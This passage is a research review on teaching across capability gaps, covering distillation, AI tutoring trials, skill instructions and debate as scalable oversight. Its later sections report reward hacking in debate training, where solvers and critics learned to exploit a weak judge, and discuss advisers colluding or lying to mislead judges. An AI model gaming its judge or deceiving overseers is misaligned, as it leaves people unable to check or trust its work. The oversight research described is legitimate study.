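3. The student trains on the rest. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the teacher's solution.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = −Σ log P(r, y | x)

where x is the problem, r is the teacher's reasoning, y is the answer and P is the probability the student gives to that exact text. The sum covers all the solutions. Suppose a solution has only three words, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, so the solution adds 3.2 to L. If training raises the second probability to 0.6, the product becomes 0.24 and the solution adds only 1.4. The formula rewards the student for matching the teacher's words, not for solving anything. Researchers then set new problems to see whether the student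 has also become better at solving them.

The strongest model doesn't always produce the best student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues cite reports of it from 2016 onwards, in an older kind of distillation where students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for the same effect using worked solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They compared students trained on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reconsiders its steps as it goes, with students trained on short solutions by a more conventional model of the same size. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion weights to one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

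| Student's weights | Long solutions | Short solutions | Stronger teacher | Weaker teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Four students from the Llama family followed the same pattern for length. Short solutions were better for every student with 3 billion weights or fewer, and long ones for every larger student.

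There is less evidence in favor of weaker teachers. Only the three smallest students, two Qwens and a Llama, did better with the weaker teacher. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did about equally well with either teacher. This is odd because the weaker teacher was the same model as the student, so a teacher 24 times its size taught it hardly anything more than its own solutions did.

Some of the differences also depend on very few questions. The average gives equal weight to all five tests, and one of them, the AIME, has only 30 questions. Two of those questions account for over 40% of the 3-billion-parameter student's advantage from short solutions.

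Mixing the two kinds of solution worked better than using either alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 after training on one long solution for every four short ones, and 45.8 when a fifth of its solutions came from the stronger teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that small students struggle partly because they lack background knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. They also found that training changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "But" the most, so the students were learning the style of a careful reasoner, and the small ones may have learned little else.

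### What happens without any teaching

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated this experiment with the published code and data, but also tested the Qwen students before training. Most of the students were worse at mathematics after distillation, so the original comparison mainly showed which teacher harmed its students less.

They also objected to keeping only the problems that both teachers had solved. This rule isolates the quality of the reasoning, but removes one of the main benefits of a stronger teacher, which is that it can solve more problems.

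For a more practical test, they chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They let each teacher use all its correct solutions. Distillation now helped consistently on 11 of the tasks with teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion weights, though on eight of those 11 the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher. Long solutions caused similar trouble on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

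The capacity gap therefore seems real, but it is no reason to avoid strong teachers in general. The results come mostly from single training runs with small test sets, so the count of eight tasks is approximate. A further test suggested that the stronger teacher helped mainly by supplying more correct solutions, not better explanations. Kajitsuka and colleagues report that the apparent benefit of one earlier remedy for the gap, probably the mixture, came largely from training settings that updated the student's weights fewer times.

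A stronger teacher might do better if it wrote with its student in mind. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher to imitate the probabilities of its 0.5-billion-parameter student. The teacher's accuracy on questions about dates fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the accuracy of students it taught rose to 38.5% before dropping to 29.0%.

To fix this, the researchers let the teacher model try different ways of solving each problem and rewarded it for the ones that suited the student model. The reward was higher if the solution was correct, if the student gave its wording a high probability, and if it used few words on routine steps. At first, the reward concentrated on the words where the two models' predictions differed most.

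On four tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the student averaged 33.1 before distillation, 39.2 after learning from the ordinary teacher and 45.5 after learning from the adapted one. Adaptation raised the teacher's average only from 67.9 to 69.4, so most of the student's extra gain probably came from how the teacher presented its knowledge. Across three methods of distillation, adapting the teacher added between 3.7 and 6.3 points for this pair of models, and between 2.6 and 3.4 for a smaller pair. The gaps between these teachers and students are narrow by the standards of 2026, and nobody knows whether a frontier model could adapt as well to a tiny student.

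### Where the comparison with explanation fails

Distillation changes the student's weights directly, over thousands of examples. A model that reads an explanation in its prompt, the text it receives before answering, keeps the same weights and loses the explanation when the conversation ends. People fall in between, because they can remember what they read but a teacher can't adjust their brains directly. A small model that gets worse when trained on long solutions might still be able to follow one in its prompt.

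Training can also pass on traits that no reader could learn from the data. In a 2025 experiment on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers also found it in two smaller open models. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the effect may not be general.

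Even if the result holds only for some training methods, the experiment shows that a trait can pass from one model to another without any explanation. A person reading those numbers would find no reason in them to prefer cats. So when a distilled student improves, the improvement alone doesn't show that it learned the reasons its teacher wrote down.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

Giving a model an explanation to read is closer to human teaching. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models one another's reasoning about 100 medical calculations, after removing any statement of the final answer. A model with 1.5 billion weights got 14% right using its own reasoning. It got 34% using the reasoning of a model with 32 billion, close to the larger model's own 38%.

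However, the models did not judge the reasoning they read well. A 20-billion-parameter model's score fell from 43% to 24% when it had to use the smallest model's reasoning. Sharing reasoning also raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. The experiment tested whether reasoning helped models answer the questions it was about, not whether they could apply it to new ones. The same was true of the students who had descriptions of chess plans in front of them.

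*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports an early test of whether a teacher model's explanations help a weaker student model with questions the teacher hasn't explained. The teacher chose some questions and explained them, the researchers put the explained questions in the student's prompt, and the student then answered other questions without help. It did better on these too. The teacher helped more when it had seen examples of explanations that corrected that student's mistakes. Deliberately misleading explanations, however, could lower the student's score to chance.

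By 2026 researchers were testing longer lessons called skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took public skills that already helped a strong model and tested them on a weaker one. In six of eight set-ups, the weaker model did worse with the skills than with no instructions.

The weaker models skipped steps that the strong model took but the instructions didn't mention. One of them, for example, recalculated a spreadsheet, saw no error message and stopped without reopening the file to check the cells it had changed. To find these missing steps, the researchers had both models attempt the same 20 or so practice tasks and compared what they did, step by step. A strong model then added the missing steps to the instructions. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy had left out steps in a similar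 way.

On 200 new spreadsheet tasks, the models from OpenAI completed the following percentages:

| Model | No instructions | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 76.5 or 81.3 |

The two figures for GPT-5.4 are for the instructions rewritten for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The rewritten instructions led to better results than no instructions in all eight set-ups, although in one the difference was a single task out of 70. They also helped with answering questions about tables, a different kind of task, where GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 44.4% with the original instructions to 69.2% with the rewritten ones.

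Better instructions didn't always narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models. GPT-5.4 began 11 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, and its lead grew to almost 30 points when both used the instructions written for the smaller model. Spelling out the steps also did little when a weak model lacked a necessary ability. On one set of data-analysis questions, it raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 19.3% to 22.0%, while the strong model scored 74.0% with the original instructions.

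### When the strongest author is not the best

In these tests, the lesson started from instructions someone else had written. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models write instructions from scratch, based on their own successes and failures during practice, and then gave the instructions to other models. The results on new spreadsheet tasks show how much it matters which model writes the instructions and which model uses them.

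| Reader | No instructions | By Qwen 4B | By Qwen 27B | By Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The smallest model gained more from instructions written by a mid-sized model than from those written by Gemini, the strongest model in the study. But it gained fewer points from the mid-sized model's instructions than the larger Qwen models did. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a good procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. Gemini did very badly with the smallest model's instructions because they were full of workarounds, such as keeping commands to a single line, for that model's own difficulties.

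The pattern depends on the task. In mathematics, the smallest author's instructions raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, close to the 72.6% it reached with its own instructions. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did better on five of six measures with rules written by the weaker Claude Sonnet than with its own. Sonnet wrote rules against basic mistakes it had made. Opus rarely made such mistakes, so it wrote few rules. Human beginners can have a similar advantage as teachers, as in the wiring experiment, but Opus was a more capable pupil than its teacher.

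Instructions may also help more when the models writing and reading them belong to the same family. In *SkillCommit* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 26.3 points from instructions written by a larger Qwen model and 20.8 points from instructions written by GPT-5.4. Results differ on which models gain most. In contrast to the spreadsheet results, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that written instructions helped smaller models more than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones already knew much of what the instructions contained.

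A wider gap in ability between teacher and learner therefore doesn't reliably make a model a worse teacher. It matters more whether the lesson includes the steps the learner would miss and asks only for steps the learner can carry out. However, without the instructions in its prompt, each model being taught returns to its original performance.

### Students who lose their tutor

People can keep what a model teaches them, but they can also let it do the work and learn less than they would have alone. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students in the trial who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam they took without help.

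Another group used a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the effect on the exam at −0.19 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of students' scores) for ordinary GPT-4 and −0.01 for the tutor. The hints prevented the harm, but students who got them learned no more than students who practised without AI.

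A much shorter experiment found a similar loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, some with AI and some without. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it skipped more of the last three problems and solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others.

A 2025 trial in university physics by Kestin and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Students used a carefully designed AI tutor and attended active-learning classes, in an order the researchers randomised. They learned more with the tutor, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), but the trial measured only immediate learning. Students could also choose how long to spend on the task, so differences in study time may partly explain the result.

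Contractor and Reyes controlled for time in their own trial by giving 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the laboratory sessions allowed AI. Students who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated the essays they wrote without help more highly than the other students' essays.

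These students had an ordinary chatbot without safeguards, the kind of tool that had harmed learning in the Turkish trial. But they were reading about a new subject, where a clear explanation can itself be useful, while the school students in Turkey were supposed to be practising a skill. The immediate test had only five questions, so a gain of 7.2 points is about a third of a question per student.

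### What the more successful tutors did

Learners seem to retain more when they do the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations and found that 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work. The students who delegated handed in better essays at first, but the advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. Since students chose how to use the chatbot, those who delegated may have been less interested in the topic from the start. The Turkish trial provides stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the hints at random. It also shows that withholding answers is not enough to make a good tutor.

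Knowing the learner's mistakes may help too. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave tutors a student's answers to a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The tutors then had an hour to teach the student, who afterwards took a second test alone. The study covered 2,383 people. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than students who watched unrelated videos, and those with an expert human tutor improved by 7.0 points more. On the 27-question test, 6.2 points is about one and a half to two more correct answers.

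Handshake AI, the company that ran and funded the study, concludes that AI and human tutoring were equally effective. The data support this for the exam's two sections combined, but not for the verbal section alone. The trial had no group that did practice questions for the hour without a tutor, so some of the gain may come from practice itself. In the mathematics sessions, students who solved more practice problems improved more, and those whose tutor replied faster sent more messages and solved more problems. Reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for a small model to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a stronger tutor could lose some of its advantage by replying slowly.

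The same study is the most direct test of whether people learn less from a more capable tutor. It compared 12 AI tutors, from a small open model to some of the strongest available that summer. Learners' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points across these tutors, and chance could explain the differences. Human experts clearly preferred some tutors' lesson plans to others, but several of the less favoured tutors taught about as well as the human tutors. Each average was uncertain by two or three points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. All the models also probably knew the GRE material well enough to teach it, so their differences in ability may not have mattered for this material.

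Trials in ordinary courses depend less on what happens in a single hour. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 4,768 students. Their lecturers planned how the courses would use AI, and the students took assessments under conditions meant to rule out AI use. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised with an AI tutor for GCSE science exams, usually taken at 16 in England, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor, which could have biased the result.

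Been Kim's proposal for a tutor that tracks what each pupil knows has also been tested almost directly. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Python course in which 770 students had the same chatbot and teaching material. For one group, an algorithm chose each practice problem to suit the student. All the students took the final exam in person without devices. The title describes these tutors as effective, but the trial tested the choice of problems, not explanations adapted to each student.

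The evidence is less clear on whether people who start further behind keep less of what they are taught. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. The junior lawyers may not have known enough to see why the assistant's drafts were good. In GRE mathematics, by contrast, the tutors clearly helped students whose starting scores were in the lower half, while the result for the top group was inconclusive. The top group had less room to improve, and the tutors could start from the mistakes each student had just made.

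## Whether a weak judge can tell which strong debater is right

Most of the teaching described so far was meant to help the student. When Saha, Hase and Bansal had a model write misleading explanations instead, its student's score could fall to chance. A learner who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one is therefore safe only with a teacher who is both honest and right, and people using a system stronger than themselves may not know whether it is both.

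Debate before a weaker judge is meant to help people in this position. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which one strong reasoner argues for a single answer. In the standard version, they assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that having people debate the answers in one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

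Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then showed the passage to the debaters but not the judges. This time judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They were also more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI ones, so more skilled debaters don't necessarily make judging harder. But Michael and colleagues warned that their judges had no strong opinions beforehand, and that the dishonest debaters may have missed better strategies or given up too easily.

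In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again with a hidden text. Carro and colleagues report in a review of this research that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

The results were less encouraging when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks of this kind in mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. But when the strong model chose which answer to defend, weak judges did much better with debate than with consultancy if the model had chosen wrongly, and only slightly worse if it had chosen correctly.

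### What a hidden text leaves out

These mixed results make sense if hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a difference in ability. Suppose the question is why a captain in a story turned his ship around. A debater who has read the story can quote the line in which the captain learns that the harbour is mined, and the judge then knows as much about the point as the debater does. An honest debater in such an experiment mainly has to find the right sentence, and some experiments helped honest debaters further by marking quotations as genuine.

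A quotation doesn't help in this way when the judge has the whole proof but can't follow it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that even a judge who knows the subject can fall for a lie if exposing it takes more reasoning than the judge can manage.

Hiding the text also leaves the judge plenty of room to improve, because someone who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. So some of the early benefit probably came from giving judges evidence rather than helping them assess it.

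*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the models' ability more directly. Judges with greater general ability picked the right side more often, but greater ability did not help the debaters, presumably because each faced an equally able opponent. The study also tested three other games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, according to Elasky and colleagues' summary, but success in all four fell as the supervised model became stronger.

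### Debates about Concorde and mirror molecules

Carro and colleagues tested judges who might begin with a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. They analysed the answers of 507 online participants.

One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the false one. In most groups, about half the participants started with a false general belief like this.

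Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Participants in the consultancy group instead questioned one copy, which argued for an assigned statement. Two other groups read a debate, answered again, and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models.

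| What people saw before answering again | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, with human discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, with AI discussion to follow | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

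The main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a correction for the number of tests, a change this lopsided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But this group started unusually low, and its final score of 53 out of 92 was not very high. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group's final lead over the consultancy group was nine percentage points, with a standard error of almost eight.

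The other two debate groups strengthen the evidence, because they followed the same procedure up to this point. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 324 people in them, 58 corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Debate therefore seems to help people, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate-only group. Confidence after a debate was at least a useful sign of accuracy. In the debate-only and human-discussion groups, judgments with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

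Combining people's judgments helped more than having people discuss them. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the after-debate figure to 65.3%. When people discussed their judgments with each other for up to ten minutes, accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

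The experiment mixes a capability gap with an information gap. The participants mainly lacked facts, such as whether Concorde ever carried passengers, although no text was hidden from them. Carro and colleagues describe their questions as simple in structure, so the results don't show whether people could judge a dispute that depends on a long chain of reasoning.

### Whether the judges could answer a related question

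Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. This comes closest to testing transfer, which Carro and colleagues say earlier debate research had not explored. The group got 50.6% right before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, and the researchers conclude that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions.

The figures don't support that conclusion. The before and after scores come from different questions, so the later questions may have been easier, and no comparison group answered them without reading a debate. The researchers also compared the 58.4% with the 50% that guessing would give. After their correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 1.0, so the result gave no reason to rule out guessing. The plausible range for the true score was 49% to 67%.

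The researchers point out that this group scored about as well as the people who answered the question they had seen debated. But with so few people, the true difference could be well over ten points in either direction.

Even a clear improvement might not mean that people had become better judges. Someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can reject any later statement that implies it didn't, without getting better at telling a sound argument from a misleading one. The scores fit this explanation, since people who began with a false general belief went from 31% to 48%, while those who began with a true one went from 73% to 71%.

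### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, with much less success. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models showed no clear change.

The commercial models already knew most of the answers, which left little room for improvement. The researchers therefore instructed the models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting scores to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 60.1% and GPT-4o's to 60.9%, but made little difference to the other three. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to argue from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the debate gave good reasons.

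Results from panels of models give some support to Voudouris, Witte and Akata's argument for diverse juries. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5% of the time and incorrect ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personalities, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve that of the identical panels.

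### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps and when it doesn't. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct.

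In the comparison condition, the judge read only the proposer's defence. The proposer always argued for an answer it had produced itself, so this version of consultancy never required it to defend something it thought false.

The study scores judges by macro-F1, because ordinary accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each kind of answer, right or wrong,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

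where TP is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly, FP is the number it wrongly gave that label, and FN is the number it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
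|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. The range in the top row reflects two versions of the judge's instructions.

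The size of the capability gap does not explain these results. The larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check what the critic said.

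The three pairs that benefited met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the study can't show how much each condition matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

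Every debater in the study found it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. They solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but scored 76–91% when checking answers. But that advantage did not guarantee a benefit for the judge. A judge that can already check an answer as well as the critic has little to learn from the critic's verdict.

Judges who saw only the critic's opening message gave the same verdict as those who saw a full debate in 94–99% of cases, so the rest of the debate changed few verdicts. When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, and their scores came to within three points of the critic's own. The weak judge could therefore benefit from the critic's skill on each problem but not do much better than the critic.

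These results don't show whether a liar could have misled the judges. The critics were free to agree with the answer, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing faults.

### Letting the advisers settle it themselves

Jiang and colleagues had the debaters cooperate instead of compete. In their method, disagreement resolution, two strong models that gave different answers look for the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the weak judge then reads the conversation and answers the question.

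The 620 test questions came from three collections of very hard, mostly graduate-level questions. On every test question, exactly one of the two advisers had initially been right. Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 19.6% correct by themselves, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading the advisers' separate arguments and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

The figure for debate is worse than it looks, because one of the two advisers was always right and a judge could score 50% by picking between them at random. Cooperation clearly did better than that, but a judge who always followed the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% without any conversation. A real judge might not know which adviser was better.

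The judges contributed very little. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues note that the judge's ability hardly matters when the advisers usually agree. When both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it.

This would also explain why the weakest judges benefited most from disagreement resolution. For one pair of advisers, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. A judge who can't follow a debate loses nothing by accepting what the advisers agree on, while a more capable judge can learn from seeing each side attack the other. The evidence for this pattern is limited, because the researchers left out the other pair of advisers, on whose questions the judges' abilities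 hardly differed.

Disagreement resolution also depends on honest advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If two advisers shared a reason to mislead the judge, they could agree on a false answer, and these judges would almost certainly have accepted it.

### Training debaters against a weak judge

In all these experiments, the debaters' behaviour stayed fixed while the judge decided. If developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, the debaters can learn which arguments persuade that judge. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

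*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes such an experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of those votes in the solution's favour.

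When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to persuade the judge with material unrelated to the mathematics. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and received the remaining share of the votes. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
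|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the same problems, so its verdicts helped train a model that was better at the task than the judge was. The steadier performance may matter more than the two extra points, because in most fields where people would want to use debate, there are no correct answers to show when training has begun to go wrong.

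The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but such a limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

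Weakening the judge made these problems worse. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than fifty words, critics often bluffed and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the criticism brought the solver's accuracy almost back to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Further turns added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but their critics had not been trained to win, so the judges needed a rebuttal less.

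In another test, the researchers trained the model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They also trained it, using the correct answers, to persuade the weak judge of the true verdict, but it made only slow progress. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the model to learn from. A strong model that can tell whether an answer is right may thus still struggle to convince a weaker one, even when it is trained to argue for the true verdict.

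### Chess players with lying advisers

In November 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI safety, tried a version of this problem on people. *Deception Chess* describes their first game. Alex, a weak player, faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, who discussed each move with him online. One was trying to help him, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose.

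The organiser roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800–900 and the advisers' at 1500–1600. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points above an opponent is expected to score about 98%. The computer seemed to be about 400 points stronger than Alex, so he would normally have lost.

Alex won, but at the end he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the game ended before he could. The liar did make up one objection, claiming that a strong-looking queen move might get the queen trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the warning had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

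The honest adviser had supported that queen move, and later recommended a good pawn push that everyone else found suspicious. The adviser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to leave out correct moves that looked like tricks. Knowing that some advisers are lying can make people reject good advice, especially when they can't see its value for themselves.

Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out who was lying. He could recognise good moves that he would never have considered, and found comparing suggestions much easier than coming up with them. But his opponent played worse than expected and gave away several pawns, so the game was an easy test.

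In a second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. He captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible mistake. He lost his queen as a result, and soon the game. Afterwards, having learned that there were two liars, he correctly named both. He was also short of time and confused by chess notation, so the wider gap in skill may not have been the main reason he lost.

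Later that month, Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, invited forum readers to question two imaginary AI advisers about a chess position, and wrote the answers for both. One adviser truthfully recommended a move that gave White an advantage worth about two pawns, while the other recommended a move that left White about two pawns behind.

One reader questioned both advisers at length, became 75% confident in the deceptive one and chose the losing move. The reader had asked detailed questions about several continuations, but accepted the deceptive adviser's claim that Black's reply refuting the move could be ruled out. Willis thought asking the honest adviser about the deceptive one's main claims would have exposed the disagreement. Even after seeing the engine's evaluation and looking six moves ahead, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning.

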